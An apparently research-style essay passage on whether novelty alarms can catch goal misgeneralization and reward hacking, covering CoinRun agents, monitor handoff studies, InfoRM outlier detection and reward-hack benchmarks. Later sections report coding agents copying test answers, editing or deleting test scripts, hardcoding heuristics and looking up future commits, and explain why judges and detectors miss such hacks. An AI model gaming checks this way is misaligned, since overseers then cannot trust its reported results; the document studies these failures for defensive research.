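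Dai and colleagues evaluated the detector on new classes and textures, but did not separately test known objects in new combinations. At a 5% false-alarm rate, with the stronger of two underlying image models, it caught an average of 61% of novel pictures across five datasets, compared with 59% for the best competing method. On the hardest dataset, whose classes closely resemble the training classes, it caught 22%. The detector needs labelled classes and a preset number of slots, though not a list of parts, and its performance drops sharply with more than six slots. Its slot labels are also only a loose guide to what a picture contains. In one ordinary photo of a kelpie, a breed of dog, it labelled slots "slug" and "stick insect", apparently because of the background.

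### Distribution shift or generalization

Researchers disagree about how to regard new combinations. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues define them as a kind of out-of-distribution input, and the failures of Mahon's networks support treating them as a hazard. On this view, a safeguard against distribution shift should flag new combinations as it would flag fog or a broken camera.

The objection to such an alarm is that generalization consists largely of handling new combinations. Most long sentences are new arrangements of familiar words, and nobody would want a language model to stop at each one. Mahon and colleagues themselves call the ability to form and understand new combinations an important part of human cognition. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) treats unseen combinations as something an image generator should learn to produce,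 and tries to extend a trained generator to a new class of them from a single example. An alarm that blocks every new combination would make a system safer mainly by preventing it from doing its intended work. With 30 independent features, it would block over 99.9% of ordinary inputs.

Part of the disagreement goes away if we ask how surprising it is that a combination is missing from the training data. In a million training pictures with the frequencies given earlier, we would expect 200 purple giraffes if colour and animal were unrelated. Finding none is strong evidence that something keeps the two apart, and a network may have learned to rely on that. A particular setting of all 30 independent features, by contrast, should appear only 0.001 times, so its absence is unsurprising. An alarm limited to surprising gaps would not interfere with most everyday generalization. It could still catch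 the white dog, or a coin away from its usual place at the end of a level in the video game CoinRun. But it would also stop a capable network from labelling a purple giraffe correctly, so it would still reduce capability somewhat.

This alarm still depends on someone choosing the right features. Suppose that in a training set of overlapping shapes, green shapes appear only in front. If the features are "colour" and "position", a green shape behind another is a new combination. If they are "colour of the front shape" and "colour of the back shape", green is a new value of the second feature, which Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues categorise separately from new combinations. Both descriptions are easy to list and check for a picture of two shapes. But an optimizer may find a failure that depends on features nobody listed, and an alarm that counts combinations of listed features will miss it.

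## Goal misgeneralization and whether an alarm would have sounded

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout training, but going right had earned as much as going for the coin. A coin in the middle of a level was a combination the agent had not seen.

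The agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, so its score alone does not show what its goal was. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar agent that got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that the agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

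Agents ran past the coin much less often when a small share of training levels had it in a random place. Koch and colleagues trained additional agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, and the failure became rarer as this share rose. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post about the same experiments, read the chart as showing that random placement in 2% of levels cut these failures to a third. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose.

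Shah and colleagues also trained an agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the last 20% of the level. This agent went for the coin wherever it was, even in the middle of a level, where no coin had appeared in training. An alarm that tracked the coin's position would catch the original agent's failure there, but it would also interrupt this agent while it was succeeding.

The agent's estimate of future reward would not have helped as an alarm. A part of the network called the critic makes this estimate during training. Koch and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images and found that it was much higher near the end of a level, while a visible coin made no discernible difference. They also built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right through the wall all 114 times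 it got there. Instead of learning to pursue the coin, the critic had learned to value the wall and the agent had learned to move right.

### Shifts that a person might miss

Some changes are much harder to notice than a moved coin. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on a grid where it earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. When the researchers let the agent run for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which were now useless, when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

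Nothing new appears on the grid in the longer episodes, and the rules stay the same. Grids without monsters may have occurred occasionally in the short episodes too, in which case the agent's failures on them are in-support. A detector that counted monsters could flag such grids, but it would sound the alarm for most of a long episode, whatever the agent was doing.

Another of their examples involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten sample conversations in which a computer evaluates a sum with two unknown variables, first asking the user for each value. Gopher correctly handled new sums with one or three unknowns. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it tended to ask a needless question first, such as what 6 was. A detector fitted to Gopher's original training text would presumably not flag 6 + 2. One fitted to the ten samples could detect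 the change in the number of unknowns, but it might also flag the sums with one or three unknowns, which Gopher got right.

Sometimes an agent goes wrong before its input contains any warning. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. In training, a partner that knew the order often went first, and the agent learned to follow it. When they substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that partner too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Any order could be the right one in some episode, so a wrong order presumably looks normal until the first penalty arrives. After that, the agent could observe its penalties, and an alarm could have used them, but the agent kept following its partner.

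### A novelty alarm tested on CoinRun

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an alarm would catch the CoinRun failure. The researchers trained one agent on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with moved coins. The first agent then played 1,000 moved-coin levels. Whenever its alarm sounded, the expert chose the action for that step. The researchers compared alarms that sounded on the same share of steps, because an alarm that sounds more often will naturally do better.

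They began with five measures of how uncertain the agent was about its next action:

- the probability of its most likely action
- the highest *logit*, the raw score that the network gives an action before converting scores to probabilities
- the probability of the action it actually chose
- the logit of that action
- the entropy of all its action probabilities

All five raised the agent's score compared with no help, even when it asked rarely, and there was no significant difference among them.

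The thresholds came from the agent's behavior on ordinary levels. An alarm set to sound on 20% of steps in those levels also sounded on about 20% of steps in the moved-coin levels, and the two rates were similar at other settings too. Overall, the agent was about as certain in levels where it was pursuing the wrong goal as in levels where it was not. The runway alarm described earlier had the same problem.

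The agent most often asked for help at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent had noticed that the expected reward was missing. A simpler explanation is that the agent was hardly ever at the wall with the level still running during training, because the coin was at the wall and touching it ended the level. If so, the uncertainty measures were responding to an unfamiliar situation that the mistake had created. Late help was still somewhat useful because a character at the wall can sometimes walk back to the coin. It would be much less useful if the mistake could not be undone.

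The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, a standard novelty detector. It trains a network to map ordinary observations into a small sphere and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. One version used the raw game image, and another used the features in the agent's second-to-last layer. The feature version was clearly better than the five uncertainty measures. The image version was barely better than them, perhaps because the coin takes up only a few pixels, while backgrounds and monsters take up many more and vary from level to level.

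None of these alarms beat asking at random. An agent that asked for help with a fixed probability at every step scored significantly higher than the agents with uncertainty measures and about as high as those with Deep SVDD. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so many come before the agent has passed the coin. The feature-based version of Deep SVDD also asked throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no connection between its requests and the appearance of a coin in the middle. Its advantage over the uncertainty measures may therefore have come from asking earlier rather than from recognizing the coin.

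### What the agent's features contain

To find out how much better an alarm could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two monitors on the moved-coin levels, with the game's reward as feedback. At each step, a monitor chose whether the agent or the expert should act. Both monitors did far better than every other method, but they couldn't be used as real safeguards because they have to be trained on the situations they are supposed to guard against.

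The monitor that received the raw image requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The monitor that received only the agent's features requested help on 6.1% of steps with a visible coin and 13.4% of steps without one. It mostly did so near ledges, where the agent might otherwise jump over a coin. Many of the coins in its training levels lay on ledges, so requesting help there worked well even though the monitor took no account of the coin.

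Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. If so, an alarm that relies on those features cannot detect that the coin has moved. The network that never learned what distinguishes dogs from cats has the same problem. The explanation is plausible because the agent can earn full reward by going right, without keeping track of the coin.

This evidence is indirect, however. The second monitor was trained to learn when to ask for help, and once it had learned a good rule about ledges, further training may have done little to make it use weaker traces of the coin. A more direct test would train a classifier to tell from the features whether a coin is on the screen. jbkjr and Langosco examined a different CoinRun agent, trained by other researchers, and their results suggest that its features did carry some information about the coin. In ordinary levels,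 one feature seemed to detect coins. In levels with moved coins, several features responded to images with coins, mixed with saws or coloured ground. They thought the agent was sensitive to the coin in a context-dependent way, but called the results somewhat inconclusive.

Jacob Hilton commented on their post that the agent had trained on the original version of CoinRun, which draws grey squares in the top left corner of the screen, while the levels with moved coins came from a later version without the squares. A novelty detector might have flagged all of these levels because the squares were missing, and a researcher could easily have concluded that it had detected the moved coin.

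The two monitors scored higher than the expert playing alone, so they must have partly learned which of the two players was better in a given spot. For this reason too, their scores are not an upper limit for novelty detection in particular. The image-based monitor does show that the screen contained enough information to determine when to ask for help. Nothing made the detectors give the coin's position more weight than the colour of the ground.

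### Later tests in other games

A follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The score subtracted a penalty for each step of help. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and asking at random, with the probability tuned in advance, was again among the strong methods. Alarms based on the agent's action scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

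They also trained monitors on the test conditions, as before. In 15 of the 19 environments, monitors given the raw observation did better than those given only the agent's features or action probabilities. This supports the idea that an agent trained only to do a task does not keep the information an alarm would need. But most of these environments did not separate two goals. The CoinRun test, for example, used levels of a different difficulty. The failures there were probably mostly lapses of skill, and an agent might well be less certain of its actions during such a lapse than when it competently pursues the wrong goal.

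More recent work suggests that agents do pursue wrong goals in an orderly way. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. Each test maze contained two objects, and they recorded which one the agent reached first, over 276 pairs. For each agent, they gave every object a rating, much like a chess player's. Ratings fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the others. Nothing in training had required the agents' choices between new pairs to be this consistent.

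They also found that when the two target objects shared a colour or a shape, swapping the two training stages could significantly change which objects the agent preferred at the end. A novelty detector fitted to the pooled training images could not distinguish these agents, just as it could not distinguish the networks retrained from different initial weights.

As a remedy, Brown and Young propose predicting an agent's goals before deployment. Their method represents the agent by a few numbers, such as how much it values each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them if each change simply moved the agent toward higher reward. The method predicted preferences well, even for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to. So far it works only for small mazes with a known list of colours and shapes. Guessing would have been risky even there, because their agents tended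 to generalize by shape, while an agent that Koch and colleagues had trained to find a yellow gem almost always preferred a yellow star to a red gem.

### When training included the levels that separate the goals

In the original CoinRun experiment, no training level had a moved coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studied what happens when such levels are rare in training. The paper calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly on the true one. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share after deployment, and scale the true reward so that an agent earns between 0 and 1 per level.

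Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward. An agent that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. Real training stops somewhat short of the optimum, say within $\delta$. If each distinguishing level can cost more than $L$, then whenever $\alpha \le \delta$ there is an agent with

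$$\text{loss in training}\;\le\;\alpha\;\le\;\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{loss after deployment}\;>\;\beta L .$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta = 1$ and $L = 0.5$, the agent would be within a thousandth of perfect in training and lose more than half a point per level afterwards. The theorem shows that such an agent can pass, but leaves open whether training will produce it.

The experiments suggest that it often will. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a maze and varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%.

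| Grid world | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top left corner | The cheese is elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | The cheese and the dish are apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones. Much longer training helped only slightly in the one world where the researchers report trying it. They also say that moving 2% of the coins in Koch's experiment was enough to prevent misgeneralization, but the commenter's reading of the chart suggests that about a third of the failures remained. The share needed in training evidently depends on the task.

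Whenever $\alpha$ is above zero, these failures are in-support. At $\alpha = 0.01\%$, a mouse that ignores cheese in the middle of the maze fails on a kind of level that made up one in 10,000 of its training levels. If every level after deployment is of this kind, such levels have become 10,000 times as common, the largest density ratio that best-of-10,000 can produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested no detectors. A detector that measured the cheese's distance from the corner could have flagged these levels at a very low false-alarm rate, but a designer who thought of that measurement could also have moved the cheese more often in training.

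### Searching for failures during training

The proposed remedy is to use an optimizer against the agent while it is still learning. The researchers measure the regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ against the best possible policy,

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is the average true reward. An adversary looks for the mix of levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains to keep this worst case as low as possible. If the agent ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, so the adversary will serve more of them.

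The second theorem shows that this works in the ideal case, where the agent can see everything about its level. Some policy is then optimal on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\delta$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\delta$ on any mix of levels, including the mix after deployment, whatever $\beta$ is. Unlike the first theorem, this one doesn't depend on how rare the distinguishing levels were.

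Real adversaries have to find those levels first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two adversaries. One saves high-regret levels from the normal stream and replays them, and the other also makes random edits to the levels it has saved. In Cheese in the Corner, all versions prevented misgeneralization when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the stream, while ordinary training needed about 10%. When the editing adversary could compute the best possible reward exactly, it succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero share they tested. If its edits could also turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, it could succeed even when the stream contained none.

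The same adversary did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests when it used a cruder estimate of the best possible reward, namely the highest reward the agent had ever earned on a level. An agent rarely earns a high reward by chance when there are only three chests, so the estimate was too low and the regret looked small. The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct on the distinguishing levels and that the training simulator can produce them. Where these assumptions hold, the method does not require a definition of what counts as novel, because it selects levels by how badly the agent does on them.

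### Keeping several candidate goals

When training data fit two goals, researchers can also keep both. Armstrong and colleagues did this for CoinRun with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. They recorded images from ordinary levels, labelled by whether they came with a reward, and then recorded the first 50 steps of play in each of 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward. ACE used these recordings to produce two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right end of the level and the other to reaching the coin.

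An agent that maximised the average of the two got the coin in 65.4% of test levels, versus 59.1% for the standard agent. In another version, a person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the right one, and an agent then trained on that candidate got the coin in 71.7% of levels. The comparison did not include an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, so it is unclear how many of the remaining misses came from a lack of skill.

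They do not explain in detail how ACE finds its candidates, but they describe a related published method, DivDis. It trains one model with several outputs, all of which must fit the labelled data, and penalises them when their predictions on unlabelled data carry the same information. The unlabelled data must therefore include cases where the goals lead to different predictions. This means collecting examples of the new situation beforehand, but not labelling them or knowing which feature matters.

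Disagreement between candidates could serve as an alarm. It would sound when a coin appears in the middle of a level, where one candidate predicts a reward and the other does not, and it might not sound for a new background that affects neither. Shah and colleagues suggest a general version, in which a system keeps all the functions that fit its training data and defers to a person when they disagree. They warn that this may be too cautious if every function has to agree. If the system instead averages over the functions, the result depends heavily on their initial weights. An ordinary ensemble might also fail to disagree, because the training that led one agent to go right would probably lead the others to go right too.

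A person can sometimes check the agent's rule directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) proposes this for decision-tree policies, which, unlike large neural networks, choose actions by a series of readable tests. Its case study uses a small grid in which the goal is always in the top right corner during training. A reader can check whether any test in the tree refers to the goal's position, without waiting for an unusual input.

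### Is goal misgeneralization novel by definition?

Most definitions of goal misgeneralization include some change from training. Koch and colleagues require that an aspect of the environment, and therefore the distribution of observations, changes after training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls two goals ambiguous when they lead to the same behavior in training but not out of distribution. If an agent did the right thing on every training input, any input on which it goes wrong must be new, which may suggest that a good enough novelty detector would catch every case.

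That argument establishes very little, since almost every input a deployed system receives is absent from its training set. It also assumes that the agent was right on *every* training input, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues require only that distinguishing levels become more common after training. The agent can fail on such levels during training too, as long as they are rare enough to have little effect on its average reward. Shah and colleagues mostly study cases with a shift, but their definition refers to a "test setting" without requiring that its inputs be new.

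Even when the distribution shifts, the detector may not be able to observe what changed. Shah and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an assistant that learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book a restaurant table whenever Alice wanted to meet a friend. During the pandemic, she asks to catch up with Bob, and the assistant again suggests a restaurant. Her request is identical to one from training, so any detector that reads only the request must give both requests the same score.

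Whether an alarm would have sounded can also depend on when someone last updated the detector. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent that never stopped learning caused the shift itself by becoming so good at chopping down trees that it cleared nearly all of them, after which few grew back. A detector fitted to the early, forested period would probably have sounded as the trees disappeared. One that kept adding the agent's latest experience to its reference data might have adjusted to the decline and stayed silent.

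## Reward hacking on ordinary tasks

GenProg, an early system that evolved computer programs by trial and selection, once had to produce a program that sorts a list. The checker tested only whether the output was in order, so GenProg's program passed by returning an empty list, which counts as sorted. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes this as perhaps the first recorded case of reward hacking in programming.

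Goal misgeneralization usually shows up when something in the environment changes, such as the position of a coin. Reward hacking needs no such change, because the fault is in the reward throughout training. Whether a novelty alarm goes off depends on whether it inspects the task, the system's behavior, or the features that the reward is based on. Sorting a list is among the most routine programming tasks, so an alarm that inspected the task would not have gone off. GenProg's behavior was odd, because a sorting program should return as many items as it receives, and an alarm that compared its output with that of working programs would probably have gone off. But the checker tested only whether the output was in order, and an alarm that inspected only that feature could not have distinguished an empty list from a correct answer.

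A learned reward model's score depends on many more features than this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists length, politeness, formatting and agreement with the user among the features that language models learn to exaggerate. The survey also gives two explanations of why exaggerating them works, which have different implications for an alarm.

In one account, strong optimization pushes answers into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered. Hacked answers would then be novel. This fits *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, which identifies such a shift as the main reason a reward model with low average error can still lead to high regret. In the other account, the reward model combines many qualities into a single score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same. If the reward model cannot tell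 the two apart, an alarm that relies on its features can't either. Both accounts are plausible, and finding out which matters more requires measurement.

### Odd solutions to routine problems

Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent had ten minutes and a folder containing the problem statement, a solution file to fill in, some test cases with their answers, and a script that ran the tests. The agent could copy the answers into its solution or edit the script. Without telling the agents, the researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

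The table shows how often each agent produced each kind of result on the 145 problems whose tests agreed with the problem statement.

| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Test answers copied into the solution | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Tests edited | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
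| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Testing script deleted | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

A heuristic solution works for many of the test cases without solving the problem in general. For example, it might solve small inputs by brute force and print 0 for every large one. Gabor and colleagues classify this as misaligned behavior but not as strict reward hacking, because it could also be an agent's best effort.

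The other nine problems had faulty tests, which accepted only one of several right answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex copied test answers on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Agents evidently cheat more when honest work can't succeed. But even here, an alarm based only on the problem statement would have had little to detect, because the fault was usually in the tests and the statement looked ordinary.

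The researchers later tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a common setup. They found no significant overall trend in hacking over time, although Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable. The problems stayed the same, so stronger models may have had less need to cheat on them and might still cheat on harder ones.

The tasks were routine, but the hacks were visible in the code. The researchers gave language models the problem statement and a description of common hacks, then had them judge each solution. Of 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code, 12 were confirmed as reward hacking. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no mistakes as judges, and GPT-5 made one, flagging a legitimate solution because it contained an adjustable parameter. People mainly reviewed solutions that at least one method had flagged,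 so these figures would not include hacks that every method missed. The judges were also told what to look for, so they were not novelty detectors.

Reward hacking is harder to judge on more complex tasks. Gabor and colleagues cite an evaluation in which METR, an organization that tests AI models, found hacks in 18 of 789 runs of GPT-5. METR's judge missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, about 70% of the flagged runs would be honest.

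Odd behavior was sometimes harmless. Gemini deleted the testing script only after its solutions had passed, probably because it had learned to clean up its own test files, and all of those solutions were correct. On one of the faulty problems, Claude's program compared its result with a list of known test answers and printed the matching one. The program had already computed the right result and used the list only because the tests required an arbitrary number of decimal places. GPT-5 flagged this solution, which looks like copying, but the human reviewers did not count it as a hack. A detector for unusual code would probably have flagged both cases.

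### Comparing a system with a trusted one

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt proposed in 2022 that engineers treat reward hacking as an anomaly to detect. They had found that an agent's behavior can change abruptly as it becomes more capable, with the true reward dropping sharply while the proxy reward stays high. Wang and colleagues describe Pan and colleagues' detector, Polynomaly, as measuring how far an agent's actions diverge from those of a trusted agent. Because it examines what the agent does, it could in principle detect a hack on an ordinary task.

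One such measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two agents' probabilities for each action, and $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$ is their average, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

The result is zero if the agents behave identically and $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, if they never choose the same action.

The results were mixed, and different detectors did best on different tasks. One likely difficulty is that a serious hack may make up only a small part of an agent's behavior. Suppose the trusted agent edits a test file on 0.1% of tasks and the suspect agent does so on 5%. The suspect agent makes these edits 50 times as often, but the divergence in this choice is only 0.016 nats, about 2% of the maximum. Two honest agents with different coding styles might easily differ by more.

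An agent also diverges from the trusted agent when it improves. If it has learned to solve problems that the trusted agent can't, it will act differently on them, and the measure doesn't distinguish this from cheating. The comparison is therefore most informative when the new agent is supposed to behave much like the trusted one, but training rarely has that purpose.

### Outliers in a reward model's features

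*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that novelty detection can catch reward hacking. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from pairs of answers which one people preferred, and a language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. In the paper's experiments, both stages used prompts from the same two collections, so the tasks were familiar to the reward model, and the hacks appeared in the answers. When asked about weird Christmas traditions, for example, one model described a few and then added a long string of good wishes and encouragement.

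Their reward model, InfoRM, limits how much information can affect its score. A language model reads the prompt and the answer, and an encoder reduces the result to a vector $S$ of 128 or 256 numbers, with some random noise added. A small network then computes the reward from $S$ alone. The aim of training is to maximise

$$I(S;Y)\;-\;\beta\, I(X;S\mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the text, $Y$ records which answer people preferred, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours information that helps predict people's preferences, and the second penalises everything else that the vector carries about the text. With a suitable $\beta$, details that do not help predict preferences should drop out.

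Mutual information is hard to compute, so the actual training loss for each pair of answers uses a bound:

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)\;+\;\beta\sum_{x\in\{w,l\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards for the preferred and rejected answers, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns their difference into a probability. The second part pulls every vector toward the same standard bell curve, which penalizes the encoder for making an answer's vector distinctive.

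The outlier test then has four steps:

1. Collect answers from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning, and compute the mean and covariance of their vectors.
2. For each answer from the trained model, compute $D^2$, its squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean.
3. Flag the answer if fewer than 1% of the original model's answers should lie that far out. If those answers follow a bell curve in $d$ dimensions, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with an average of $d$. With 128 dimensions, the threshold is about 168.
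4. Use the share of flagged answers as a measure of how serious the hacking is.

Miao and colleagues tested this on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on prompts from 15 datasets, using GPT-4 to label which answers were hacked. For every model and dataset, most answers that weren't hacked stayed close to the original model's answers, and the hacked ones lay much farther away. During training against an ordinary reward model, the share of such outliers was low at first and then rose sharply. In tests with one of the models, stopping training based on this measure gave better results than training to the end or adding a KL penalty.

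They also subtracted a multiple of the distance from the reward during training. On harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the answers of a Llama 2 model trained with this penalty 39% of the time, preferred those of a model trained with InfoRM alone 16% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Wang and colleagues warn that a model can learn to game any measure that affects its training. In these experiments, though, GPT-4 also labelled fewer answers as hacked. Its labels did not depend on the distance, so the penalty apparently reduced the hacking rather than just hiding it from the detector.

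The test's success depended on both the features and the distance measure. In an ordinary reward model's features, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacks. Even in InfoRM's features, hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily under plain Euclidean distance. The same test might therefore work much worse on an existing reward model.

The labels also limit the evidence. GPT-4 counted an answer as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. Most readers would notice these fairly crude failures. An answer that flattered the user or confidently stated something false would have counted as normal, so a catch rate based on these labels would cover only those three faults.

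The test's false alarm rate is also unclear. To make the bell curve fit, the researchers discarded the most extreme of the original model's answers before running the test. A threshold set on the remaining answers may flag more than 1% of the full set. Because "normal" means normal for the model before reinforcement learning, a bad habit the original model already had would also count as normal.

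### Judging transcripts alone and in groups

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, built TRACE, a benchmark with much subtler hacks. It consists of 517 transcripts of a coding agent working with a user, 268 of which contain a hack. The tasks are ordinary software engineering, such as validating payments or calibrating sensors. In one transcript, the user needs code to run within a time limit, and the agent manipulates the limit instead of making the code faster.

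The transcripts are synthetic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them under instructions to make each hack emerge gradually and be hard to spot. Three software engineers then reviewed them and rejected about a fifth.

The detectors were language models that received a short definition of reward hacking and either one transcript or a group of five or ten. The best, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged transcripts singly and 63% when it could compare them. The paper at one point describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but defines the score as a *macro F1*, which is not a catch rate. For each class, hacked and honest,

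$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},$$

where precision is the share of transcripts assigned to the class that really belong to it, and recall is the share of the class that the detector finds. The macro F1 is the average of the two results.

Very different detectors can get the same score. On TRACE's mix of transcripts, a score of 45% fits a detector that catches one hack in eight and never flags an honest transcript, but also one that flags a random 22% of all transcripts. A detector that flags nothing would score about 33%, and one that flags a random half would score 50%, more than GPT-5.2 did on single transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 was most like the first detector when judging transcripts one at a time, as it never flagged an honest one but missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it saw transcripts in groups of ten.

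Comparing transcripts helped every model, presumably because the honest ones showed what normal work looks like. Deshpande and colleagues varied the share of honest transcripts in a group from 25% to 90%. With more honest transcripts, every model was better at identifying the type of hack in the transcripts it correctly flagged.

The type of hack mattered even more. Models scored between 0.6 and 0.95 at identifying hacks such as editing tests or targeting particular test cases, but between 0 and 0.4 on hacks such as misusing a tool to obtain the answer or padding code with comments to make it look better. The harder ones consist largely of actions that are normal in themselves, so someone has to understand the purpose of the task to see what is wrong.

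The models also tended to accept a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted the result or if the agent had disclosed its shortcut. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so newer models may well do better. But the model that reached 63% already had two advantages over ordinary novelty detection, prior knowledge of reward hacking and access to the whole transcript.

### Cheating that passes for honest work

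Some of the heuristic solutions in EvilGenie were hard to detect from their test results. Three of Claude's passed every visible and held-out test without solving the problem in general. No solution that copied test answers passed all of these tests on the problems with sound tests.

Held-out tests work well against copying because the agent hasn't seen the answers, but they work less well against a heuristic. They are a random sample of the same test cases, so if the original tests rarely include a difficult kind of input, the held-out tests rarely will either. A heuristic that gives the wrong answer on a share $e$ of the inputs the test writer tends to choose passes ten held-out tests with probability $(1-e)^{10}$, which is 60% for $e = 5\%$ and 90% for $e = 1\%$. If users later supply the difficult inputs more often than the test writer did, the error rate could be much higher than $e$.

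A novelty alarm on the test results would not have helped either, because a hack that passes every test produces the same results as a correct solution. An alarm would have to inspect the code or the agent's internal reasons for writing it. Even the code may look ordinary, because legitimate programs also treat some inputs as special cases.

An agent can also cheat using only ordinary actions. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, agents looked up later changes to the code they were supposed to repair. Programmers routinely consult a project's history, and an agent would use the same commands to find a bug's origin or its solution. An alarm would have to check whether the changes were made after the bug report, which is easy once someone has thought to include that check.

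### How an exploit becomes normal

The exploits described so far were unusual compared with a fixed set of honest behavior, but training can remove this difference. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models on checkable tasks, the model produces several solutions to the same problem, a checker scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring solutions more likely. The groups in TRACE imitate this arrangement.

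Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a hard problem. Seven are honest attempts that fail, and one passes by editing the tests. Only that one gets a reward, so training makes editing the tests more likely. The exploit is still rare at this point, and a detector fitted to earlier solutions could flag it. If nobody intervenes, the model will edit the tests more often on later hard problems and earn more reward for doing so.

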